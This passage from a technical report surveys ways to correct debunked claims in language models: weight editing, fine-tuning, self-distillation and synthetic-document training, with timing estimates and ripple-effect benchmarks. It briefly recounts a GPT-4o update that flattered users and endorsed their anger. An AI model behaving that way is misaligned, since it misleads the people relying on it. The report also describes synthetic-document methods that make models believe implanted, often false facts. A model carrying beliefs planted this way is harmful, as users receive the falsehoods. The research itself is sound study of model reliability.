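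A good correction is also longer than a typical edit. Park and Jo found that 98% of 20,877 CounterFact answers were a single token for LLaMA 3. High success rates on CounterFact therefore mostly measure single-word edits, whereas an accurate answer about hydroxychloroquine needs at least "did not help hospital patients". Researchers have started to work on editing longer text. AnyEdit, for example, edits a passage piece by piece.

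An edit can also fail when the prompt takes a different form. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted facts as answers to questions, then asked the model to complete a sentence with the same fact. About 70% of the successful edits failed this test. For example, a model that had learned to answer "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth still completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869. The examples come from GPT-2 XL, which was not trained for conversation, so current chatbots may do better. Still, a provider should test an edit on more than direct questions.

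### When nothing replaces the false answer

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all choose the new value by making $o^*$ more likely, so they need an $o^*$ to start. With the fabricated picture of a burning power station, inserting "zero" after the prompt "The number of people who died in the fire was" would imply that there was a fire. The provider could make the model continue with "not a real figure, because the fire never happened", but this would attach the denial to one prompt. Questions about the cause of the fire or the owner of the power station might need separate edits.

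Another option is to make the old answer less likely without choosing a new one. This resembles contraction, the operation that an "unsettled" verdict requires, but it doesn't control what the model answers instead. If the false death toll was 42, a model that now answers 43 has met the objective. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) unintentionally produced a similar result in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* when they trained edited models further. One model originally placed the engraver Laurent Cars in Paris, and an edit changed this to Philadelphia. Further training erased the edit, but the model then answered London instead of returning to Paris.

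For an "unsettled" verdict, the provider could insert "unproven" as the new object, which would have been a good edit for hydroxychloroquine in April 2020. But in June the provider would have had to change "unproven" to "ineffective", and AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits would then get in the way. The old correction's key would be in $K_p$ and the same key would be in $K_1$. For a single layer and a single key $k$, the formula gives

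$$\Delta k = \frac{a}{2a + 1}\,R, \qquad a = k^{T}Pk,$$

so the second edit closes less than half of the gap. Without the earlier edit, the fraction would be $a/(a+1)$, which can come close to 1. A provider using AlphaEdit would therefore need to remove a superseded correction from $K_p$ before inserting the new verdict.

### How long an edit takes

Computing time is hardly an obstacle. The figures for GPT-J come from the MEMIT paper, and those for LLaMA 3 come from *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

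| Method | Model | Time for 10,000 edits | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-J | 98 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| MEMIT, all at once | GPT-J | 7.4 hours | 2.7 seconds |
| ROME | GPT-J | 12.3 hours | 4.4 seconds |
| MEMIT, one at a time | LLaMA 3 (8B) | 16 hours | 5.8 seconds |
| AlphaEdit, one at a time | LLaMA 3 (8B) | 18 hours | 6.5 seconds |

MEND, an older method that trains a second network to propose weight changes, was fast but had almost no effect on the model at this scale. MEMIT's speed depends on the setup. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that MEMIT took about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, but 3.6 hours for a LLaMA model at lower numerical precision.

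Even ten edits for one claim would take about a minute, far less than the hours or days that fact-checkers need, so most of a provider's own delay would come from writing and testing the edits. Editing larger models would take longer. The largest model in any of these experiments, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion weights, and most of the models have 8 billion or fewer. None of the experiments involved a deployed commercial chatbot.

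### Keeping edits outside the weights

Some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections separately. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) describes one such method, SERAC, which saves each correction in a memory. A classifier decides whether each incoming question falls within the scope of any saved correction. If it does, a second model answers using the most relevant correction. Otherwise, the original model answers.

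GRACE does the matching inside the network. It keeps a list of internal vectors, each with a replacement, and substitutes the replacement when a question produces a vector close enough to one on the list. WISE copies part of the network, writes edits into the copy, and sends each question through either the copy or the original.

These designs reduce the risk of damaging the model, but they can fail to match questions with the right corrections. An irrelevant question should get exactly the answer it got before, as long as the software recognises it as irrelevant. But the software has to match "is that malaria pill any good for covid?" to the hydroxychloroquine correction without also matching a question about lupus. A database of verdicts has the same weakness. But a provider using SERAC could delete one correction without affecting the others, and could probably store a correction as a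 full sentence, such as "the fire never happened". When the MEMIT paper appeared, SERAC's developers had tested it with only 75 edits, far fewer than a busy provider would need.

### Why models break after many edits

In Gupta and colleagues' tests, repeated editing damaged GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in two phases. At first the models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then a single edit made the model lose nearly all the earlier edits and fail the language tasks, and new edits no longer worked. The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a model learns something new.

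With ROME, the model failed suddenly after 100 to 1,000 edits. The edit that triggered the failure also ruined a fresh copy of the model when it was the first edit applied. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. With MEMIT, the model lasted for about 1,400 edits. The edit that finally broke it did no harm as the first edit to a fresh copy, so the damage must have accumulated. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a revised version of ROME later removed the sudden collapse but not the slow decline.

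Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for this. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T},$$

each of which responds to one input direction $v_i$ and produces one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. When the researchers kept only the strongest patterns, amounting to 5% of the total strength, LLaMA 3 still had about 63% of its original performance on general language tests. Random changes to the strong patterns did much more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones.

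They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in rounds of 100. Performance fell quickly after about 1,000 edits and had almost vanished by the end, when the strongest patterns pointed in nearly new directions. The timing doesn't prove that the change in these patterns caused the decline, because the overall measure of them dropped sharply only after about 1,500 edits. Better evidence comes from REVIVE, which protects the strong patterns by removing any component of an update that touches them. Models edited with REVIVE added retained an average of 86% of their general performance after 10,000 edits, whereas MEMIT alone had collapsed by 3,000 edits and AlphaEdit alone by 8,000.

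When the researchers extended the test to 20,000 CounterFact edits, the model edited using AlphaEdit with REVIVE still rated the new answer as more likely on 97.5% of the original prompts and 87% of rewordings. But on questions about other subjects, it rated the true answer as more likely only 58% of the time, compared with 90% before editing. Although the model still worked, the edits had also affected many facts they weren't meant to change.

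Liu and colleagues compared sequential editing with calculating all the edits together. They proved upper limits on how much the size of the weights can grow after $t$ edits.

| How the method treats earlier edits | Examples | Greatest possible growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | ROME, MEMIT one at a time | Proportional to $t$ |
| Protects them | AlphaEdit | Proportional to $1 + \log t$ |
| Recalculates everything as one batch | Liu and colleagues' method | Constant |

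Their method keeps two running totals, to which each new correction adds a term. With $r_i$ as the gap for correction $i$, measured on the original weights $W_0$, the calculation is

$$W_t = W_0 + B_tA_t^{-1}, \quad A_t = \lambda_2K_0K_0^{T} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_ik_i^{T}, \quad B_t = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_ik_i^{T},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between new and old facts. Because every result starts from $W_0$, the distortions from one edit don't feed into the next. The sums also suggest a clean way to withdraw a correction, which is to subtract its terms and recalculate. This exactness holds only if the method edits one layer, or several layers independently.

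After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, a more recent model, the method produced the new answer for 91% of the original prompts but only 49% of rewordings. This test is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' because the new answer must be the model's first choice. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. Locality was very low, at 8.8%, but it had already been 11.3% after 1,000 edits. Park and Jo warn that a similar measure also depends on how many of the neighbouring facts the model could recall before editing, so the 8.8% figure may overstate the damage.

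Liu and colleagues report a time of 9 hours for 10,000 edits, about half of AlphaEdit's. They used a faster version of the calculation, in which rounding errors build up. On Qwen3-8B, this version succeeded on only 81% of the original prompts.

Estimates of when a method fails vary with the setup. AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 single edits in Liu and colleagues' main comparison, but Zhang and colleagues report that it still preferred the new answer 94% of the time after 3,000. A provider that corrects one claim a week, at ten edits per claim, would make 520 edits a year, which AlphaEdit can probably handle. Correcting five claims a day would take 18,250 edits a year, close to the most that any of these studies tested.

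### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Providers often train a model further after its release, as do customers adapting it to their own work. In the published version of *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng and colleagues edited models, fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning tasks and then retested the edits. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, the edits' success rate fell by an average of 38% of its earlier value when they trained all the weights, and by 29–30% when they used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, or a variant called DoRA.

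Results vary widely around these averages. Full fine-tuning reduced editing success by only 4.5% in GPT-J but by 74% in Llama 2, so nobody can safely predict the loss for a new model. AlphaEdit's corrections were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. After 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's success rate by 10 percentage points and AlphaEdit's by 35. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because AlphaEdit's protective method writes corrections into directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without making the model worse at its training task.

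Wen and Zhang found that fine-tuning also erased edited facts more readily than facts learned in pretraining. In GPT-2 XL, they largely prevented this by training only the last eight of the 48 layers, far from the edit. But leaving the edited layers alone isn't always enough. When Cheng and colleagues trained every layer of Llama 2 except the edited ones, success on 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 96% to 72%, but it was 98% when they trained all the layers. They think training fewer layers forces larger changes in each, which disrupts the edit more. Wen and Zhang's edits may have survived because most of the network was kept fixed.

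The simplest precaution is to fine-tune first and edit afterward, then retest every correction after any further training. A provider can do this with its own models. A customer who fine-tunes an edited copy may lose some of the corrections without noticing, and would need the list of edits and a set of test questions to restore them.

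## Can a model be fine-tuned on each new correction without forgetting?

Fine-tuning can add thousands of corrections to a research model with almost no loss on general tests, as long as the developer trains on them together and changes only a small part of the network. Training on one correction at a time does far more damage. The training may take only a few hours, but testing and release make a fine-tuned fix slower than a notice in the system prompt. OpenAI's announced updates to ChatGPT's models are usually weeks apart.

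### What one training step changes

In each step, the training software gives the model a batch of text and calculates the loss, which is high if the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. It then calculates the gradient, a list of how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_b.$$

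Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g_b$ for the batch's gradient and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The step also changes the loss on every other text. For a text $u$ with gradient $g_u$, the change is roughly

$$\Delta L_u \approx -\eta\, (g_u \cdot g_b).$$

The model also gets better at predicting $u$ if $g_u \cdot g_b$ is positive, and worse if it is negative. The sentences "hydroxychloroquine does not work against COVID-19" and "hydroxychloroquine works against lupus" rely on many of the same weights but have opposite words after the drug's name. Training on the first will therefore probably make the second less likely.

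A pretraining batch covers many subjects, so the side effects of individual texts partly cancel out, and text about lupus comes up often enough to repair damage to that fact. If a batch consists of 64 paraphrases of one correction, their gradients point in nearly the same direction, and no other text counteracts them. According to *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), the basic cause of catastrophic forgetting is that a model uses one set of weights for everything it learns, so new training interferes with old knowledge unless the developer trains on both at once.

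Researchers measure forgetting by testing the model on tasks unrelated to the new material before and after training. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) averages six tests of general knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. Such an average could stay the same even if the model forgot that hydroxychloroquine treats lupus. A falling score can also overstate the loss, because the model may still have the knowledge but answer in the wrong form after picking up the style of its training text.

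### LoRA and sparse memory

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

$W_0$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns and stays fixed. Training changes only $B$, which has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, which has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The developer chooses a small number for the rank $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Training $B$ and $A$ instead of $W_0$ reduces the number of trainable weights from $mn$ to $r(m+n)$.

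In the model that Lin and colleagues used, one feed-forward matrix is 8,192 by 2,048, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, LoRA instead trains two small matrices with a total of $32 \times (8{,}192 + 2{,}048) = 327{,}680$ weights, or 2% as many. At rank 256, it trains about 2.6 million, or 16%. The two small matrices form an adapter, which the provider can store as a separate file.

Training fewer weights does not confine the change to one subject. The adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$ to the output for every input $x$, and that term is unlikely to be zero for an input about hydroxychloroquine and lupus.

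Lin and colleagues tested how much LoRA helps by teaching a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Each batch contained only paraphrases of one fact. They then measured how far the model's score fell on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions not used in the training.

| What they trained | Fall in the Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| LoRA adapters | 71% |
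| A few slots in a memory layer | 11% |

The falls are relative, so 89% would take a score of 50 down to 5.5. The memory layer, which replaced one of the model's 22 feed-forward parts, is a table of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model looks up only the few slots that match best, 32 for each of four parallel lookups. Training all the slots that a batch used still caused substantial forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot $i$ a score,

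$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{N+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $c_i$ is how often the batch used the slot and $n_i$ is how many of $N = 1{,}000$ batches of ordinary web text used it. A slot that every ordinary batch uses scores zero. They trained only the 500 highest-scoring slots for each batch, about 0.05% of the table.

For hydroxychloroquine, this scoring could select the wrong slots. Ordinary web text rarely mentions the drug, so a slot that helps the model recall its use in lupus might score as highly as one that stores the COVID-19 claim. A provider could reduce the risk by adding text about lupus and malaria to the ordinary batches used for comparison.

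Part of the advantage in the table comes from the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues used the best one for each method, though the memory layer still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser. A greater obstacle is that they added the memory layer before pretraining, which a provider can't do for a model already in service. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and reports rapid learning with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

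### Training on all the corrections together

A provider can also prevent forgetting by mixing old training data into each batch, which researchers call replay. The old data contributes gradients that counteract the damage from training on the new text alone. Lin and colleagues accept that replay works but object that the amount of old material keeps growing. Developers train chatbots in several stages, on web text, example conversations and safety exercises, and would need to replay some data from each. Providers that bought a model or downloaded its weights may not have the original data.

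Replaying the earlier corrections is much easier, because there are far fewer of them. Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning got its poor reputation in editing research largely because earlier researchers left out this replay and trained on one correction at a time. To test the effect of training order, they taught 1,000 facts to the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 both ways, keeping everything else the same.

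| Fine-tuning method | Facts learned, one after another | Facts learned, repeated passes over all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One feed-forward part | 75% | 99.7% |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 4% | 91% |

After its feed-forward part was trained on one fact after another, the model recalled 96% of the last 200 facts but only 51% of the first 200. Repeated passes raised recall to at least 97% in every group, but they did not fully protect the model's other abilities, and its average on five general tests fell from 57 before training to 39. Computing each step from several facts instead of one recovered much of this loss, because the average of several gradients depends less on any one fact.

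Yang and colleagues also compared 160 places in the network to train. Training almost any of them could teach the model the facts, but training a single matrix in a later layer usually did the least damage elsewhere. Training all the weights worked so badly that they left it out of the comparison. With the best settings, LLaMA 3 learned 99% of 3,000 facts, and its general score fell by only 0.2 points. A model with 72 billion weights then learned 99.8% of 100,000 facts, and its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

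These results are much better than those of Lin and colleagues, who deliberately studied a model that has to learn each fact as soon as it arrives. A provider rarely has to work that way, since it can retrain on all its corrections whenever it adds one. Training LLaMA 3 took 0.27 to 0.54 seconds per fact. At that rate, training on a year of corrections, with five claims a day and ten edits per claim, would take about 80 minutes to three hours.

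The method still has some of the weaknesses of knowledge editing. Each fact was one question with a short answer, and the model recalled only 58% of the 100,000 facts when the questions were reworded. The general tests also did not include questions about neighbouring facts.

### Merging adapters

Instead of training on all its corrections together, a provider could train a separate adapter for each week's corrections, always starting from the original model, and then add the adapters to the weights:

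$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i B_iA_i.$$

The factor $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of adapter $i$. Training one week's adapter can't overwrite earlier ones because it never changes their weights. But the adapters can still interfere with one another in the same model, since each was trained without the others.

The provider can limit the damage by choosing a smaller $\lambda_i$, but within one layer this weakens the correction and the side effects in the same proportion. A smaller $\lambda_i$ helps only if the model still gives the corrected answer when the correction is weaker, which is plausible when training has made that answer far more likely than it needs to be.

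### Training a model on its own answers

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce text that someone else wrote, often in a style it would not have used. Shenfeld and colleagues instead have the model learn from its own answers, a method they call self-distillation fine-tuning. One copy of the model, the student, answers a question without help. A second copy, the teacher, has the new information in its context. The software compares the probabilities that the two copies give each token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's toward the teacher's. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the new information and $y$ the student's answer, the basic loss is

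$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi(y|x,c)}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's. In practice, a version that measures the gap in the opposite direction worked better.

For the hydroxychloroquine claim, $c$ could be the text of a system-prompt notice. If the student starts to write that the drug is effective against COVID-19, the teacher gives "effective" a low probability, and training lowers the student's probability for that word. If the question is about lupus, the teacher's answer should be almost the same as the student's, so training changes little. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit changes in this way. In one experiment on learning to use software tools, it moved a model almost twice as far from its original behavior as the teacher was.

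Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which came after the training data of their model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

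An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025 without naming a disaster. The first row shows that the model hardly learned anything from the raw articles, so simply training on published fact-checks may not work for providers.

The evidence on forgetting comes from separate experiments, in which the same model learned to answer chemistry questions, reason about medical problems and use tools. Self-distillation was the only method that taught a new skill without significant losses on the six general tests, though small losses remained. It took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning because the teacher made poor use of the information in its context, but its advantage grew with model size.

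Self-distillation may be especially useful for models that write out their reasoning before answering, as many current ones do. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained such a model on medical answers that included no reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31% to 24%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 44% and shortened responses by only 9%. But *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines cases in which self-distillation fails to improve these models.

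Correcting a debunked claim is also harder than learning about a new disaster, because the model already has a wrong answer. The teacher may repeat the old claim even with the correction in its context, as the models that Sun and colleagues tested often did, and training on that answer will reinforce the error. A provider should therefore check the teacher's answers before training on them.

### How developers write the training text

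Synthetic document fine-tuning starts from a description of the world in which the new fact is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, write several paragraphs that give the fact, its background and its likely consequences. A language model then turns the description into thousands of documents in four steps:

1. It lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
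2. It proposes specific documents of each type.
3. It writes each document in full.
4. It criticises and revises each draft.

Slocum and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each fact. They put a short marker at the start of every synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the model brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that measures against this problem also affect how far the model adopts the new fact, so a provider would have to tune the mixture of synthetic documents and web pages.

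Slocum and colleagues compared varied documents with paraphrases of the original description, using 40,000 texts in each case. The paraphrases worked about as well when the researchers asked the model directly about the fact, but much worse when the model had to apply it in a task or an estimate that didn't mention it. This is probably because a paraphrase only trains the model to state the fact, whereas a recipe, a safety manual and a budget each train it to write something different that depends on the fact. Facts taught with varied documents also held up better under challenge than facts supplied in prompts or edited in with AlphaEdit.

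Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, found that the choice of training text also affects forgetting. They put each new fact in a short background story and had the model write questions that require the fact as one step in the reasoning. They then distilled the answers into a LoRA adapter. In one test with invented changes to real facts, the model afterward answered 83% of questions about neighbouring facts correctly, compared with 61% when the same distillation used only rewordings of the direct question and 53% with ordinary fine-tuning. With more realistic changes, such as a company's new chief executive, all three methods scored between 88% and 92%, so the choice may matter less for ordinary updates.

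For hydroxychloroquine, the documents could include a hospital protocol for COVID-19, a pharmacist's leaflet for lupus patients, a history of the RECOVERY trial and an exam question for medical students. The leaflet would help the model retain the fact that the drug treats lupus. This approach also suits the invented power-station fire, which knowledge editing handles badly. The developer could generate maintenance records and local news in which the station keeps running.

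If the documents contained invented doctors, quotations or statistics, the model would learn those falsehoods too. Slocum and colleagues found that removing people and institutions from the documents, or replacing invented ones with real ones, made little difference to how well the model learned the fact. Realism mattered much less than stating the fact clearly and consistently. A provider could therefore leave out every detail it can't verify.

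All of this evidence comes from teaching models to treat claims as true, usually false ones, whereas a provider would need to remove a false claim. That limitation applies even to the one topic of the five in *Narrow Finetuning* that comes close to the hydroxychloroquine case, a false account of the FDA's approval of a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Documents that deny a claim have to mention it repeatedly, which could strengthen the association between hydroxychloroquine and COVID-19 treatment. Writing most of the documents about what doctors do instead is probably safer.

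### How long a fine-tuned fix takes

The documents for one fact are cheap to generate. In Slocum and colleagues' main experiments, they averaged about 500 tokens, and 40,000 of them cost about $80 with one small commercial model or $16 with another. Plausible facts needed fewer documents, and the effect typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 for each fact. Many copies of the model can write at the same time, so a few hours should be enough, although someone still has to check the description they work from.

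Training time can be estimated from a standard rule of thumb, about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the web pages are as long as the synthetic documents, a full run for the 70-billion-weight model covers 40 million tokens and needs

$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (4\times10^{7}) \approx 1.7\times10^{19}$$

operations. A server with eight modern AI chips could do this in about an hour and a half. Retraining on a hundred corrections together, with 10,000 documents and 10,000 web pages for each, would take the same server about a day and a half.

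Testing each correction could take longer than training the model on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks an updated model goes through before it reaches ChatGPT users: automated tests, experts trying the model by hand, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. These checks did not stop an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The automated tests and the user trial had looked good, and OpenAI released the update although some testers felt something was off. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own. A correction could similarly pass its own tests and still cause problems when combined with other changes.

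In the same episode, changing the prompt was faster than changing the weights. OpenAI took two days to release the update and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that it had gone wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours even though that model was already trained and tested.

A model's weights can be updated frequently. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a coding tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Collecting the data, training, testing and release take about five hours in total, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. But the model learns which code users keep, and its tests cover coding. After a medical correction, developers would need to check the model's other medical answers,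 and users' reactions are a poor guide to whether a drug works.

The evidence for weekly updates to a general chatbot is weaker. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026), an article on a small technology site, reports that xAI updates the model's capabilities every week based on how people use it. The article does not show that the weights change each time or that the updates add new facts.

OpenAI announces updates less often. Its *Model Release Notes* lists changes to the fast "Instant" models in ChatGPT on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026, most of them to tone and style. A correction that just missed the 16 March update would have been delayed ten weeks, until the next one. New models can also include corrections, and *ChatGPT release notes* records the arrival of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, seven weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

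The table below gives rough estimates for a provider that already has a verdict. The fast schedule assumes something like Cursor's automated process, and the careful one includes the kinds of checks OpenAI describes.

| Step | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Write and check the documents | 3 hours | 1 day |
| Train | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Run automated tests, including neighbouring facts and earlier corrections | 2 hours | 12 hours |
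| Have experts check it and try it with a few users | Skipped | 3 days |
| Release | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Total | 8 hours | 6 days |

If interest in a claim halves every day, the fast schedule would correct the model in time for 79% of the questions people ask after the verdict, and the careful schedule would do so for less than 2%. If interest halves every 30 days, the figures are 99% and 87%. Careful fine-tuning is much too slow for most breaking rumours but quick enough for a belief as persistent as the one about hydroxychloroquine.

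A provider can avoid most of the delay by adding a notice to the system prompt on the first day and using the same text as the teacher's context in self-distillation. Once the retrained model answers correctly without the notice, the provider can delete it and make room for the next one.

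## Does a corrected model also correct what follows from the claim?

Correcting a claim in a model's weights often doesn't correct what follows from it. Small models that recall a newly taught fact almost perfectly correctly answer only about 30% of the questions that use it as an intermediate step. A training method published in November 2026 raised this to between 62% and 71%. Models that reason before they answer can do very well with realistic updates, but their reasoning can also lead them back to the old answer.

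### What should change and what should stay

If hydroxychloroquine doesn't help people with COVID-19, hospitals have no reason to stockpile it for them, and travellers have no reason to pack it in case they catch the disease. But travellers who take it on medical advice to prevent malaria should keep taking it, and so should patients who take it for lupus.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effects of an edit as the other facts that should change with it, and the edit's severity as the number of those facts. Moving Rome to France would be a severe edit, because it would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in Rome. Giving the musician Prince another sibling would change far fewer facts. The severity of the hydroxychloroquine correction is hard to count because much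 of what follows from it is advice rather than facts.

### Six kinds of related question

Cohen and colleagues also built RippleEdits, a test of ripple effects. It contains about 5,000 edits built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with questions about other facts at most two steps away from each edit. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) used it to test AlphaEdit, the editing method designed to protect existing facts, on 100 separate edits about well-known subjects. The hydroxychloroquine questions below are illustrations and do not come from RippleEdits.

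| Criterion | After Prince gains a new sibling | A hydroxychloroquine equivalent | AlphaEdit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The new sibling also has Prince as a sibling | "Which drugs help COVID-19 patients?" | 21% |
| Compositionality I | "What is the profession of Prince's sibling?" | "Should our hospital order hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19?" | 48% |
| Compositionality II | "Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" | "Does the malaria drug that Trump promoted work against COVID-19?" | 0% |
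| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | "Does Plaquenil work against COVID-19?" | 100% |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | "What else does hydroxychloroquine treat?" | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person | "What are the side effects of hydroxychloroquine?" | 60% |

The perfect score on aliases is encouraging, but "Prince Roger Nelson" contains the original name, so the result may not carry over to "Plaquenil", which looks nothing like "hydroxychloroquine". The 21% for logical generalization suggests that an edited model could call the drug ineffective and still list it as a COVID-19 treatment. The zero score is probably because these editors attach an edit to the subject's name, and a phrase like "the founder of Paisley Park Records" does not contain that name. MEMIT also scored zero, as did SUIT, the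 researchers' own method.

Whether lupus patients would be safe may depend on how the provider writes the edit. If the edit changes the list of diseases that the drug treats, lupus falls under preservation, where AlphaEdit scored 100%. If it changes the drug's effect on COVID-19, lupus falls under relation specificity, where AlphaEdit answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. The perfect score is weak evidence, because there is on average only one preservation question for every two edits about well-known subjects. Those questions are also asked after an item is added to a list, whereas debunking removes one.

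In Park and Jo's own run of 100 such edits, the number that the model demonstrably accepted ranged from 18 to 99, depending on the model and method. RippleEdits scores only those accepted edits, so they warn that two methods' scores may come from quite different sets of edits.

Logical generalization is also harder for popular subjects. In the original tests with GPT-J, ROME scored 54% on it for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more facts connected to them. Hydroxychloroquine, which millions of people argued about in 2020, is probably closer to the popular subjects than to the random ones.

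Editing methods can also change facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but the edits also disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The disturbance was greater when the facts to be preserved had similar internal representations. This is only a correlation, but it is worrying for a drug with several uses, because correcting a claim about one use could disturb accurate facts about the others.

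### Answers the model can copy

Average scores on RippleEdits can make a method look better than it is. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that the answer appeared word for word in the edit for 31.9% of their test questions. A model can get these right by repeating what it has just learned.

They then tested a model with about a billion weights on each group separately. Training all the weights on the new fact raised accuracy from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions with a copyable answer, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the rest. The best existing editor reached only 12.7% on the rest. PropMEND, which trains a second network to adjust each weight update so that the model can answer related questions, reached 22.4%. Putting the new fact in front of the question also gave 22.4%.

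A model can copy the answer to "Is hydroxychloroquine effective or ineffective against COVID-19?", but not to "Should my father ask for a prescription?" or most other questions on which people act. PropMEND also did much worse on unfamiliar material. In a second test built around well-known entities, it answered 64.0% of questions when it had trained on the same kinds of entities and relations, and 17.7% when both were new. A provider dealing with a new rumour should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

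An alternative is to work out the consequences beforehand and edit those too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from Wikidata, such as "the first lady is the president's wife", and keeps those that the model rates as generally true. When an edit triggers a rule, the software derives the new consequence and inserts it together with the edited fact. With MEMIT on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, this raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%.

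It also lowered success on the original edits from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits about one subject badly. Most edits for a debunked drug claim would share a subject, so a provider should use a version of MEMIT that fixes this problem. The version that Dong and colleagues tested succeeded on 98.2% of the original edits. The provider would also have to write its own rules about prescribing and stockpiling. A careless rule, such as "Nobody should take a drug that trials have found ineffective", could be dangerous because it would imply that lupus patients should stop their treatment.

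### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an edited model also updates what follows from the edit, using questions that link two to four facts. Researchers call each link a hop. Answering "Who is married to the British prime minister?" requires knowing who the prime minister is and whom that person married. If an edit changes the prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model's answer should change too, even though the edit doesn't mention a spouse.

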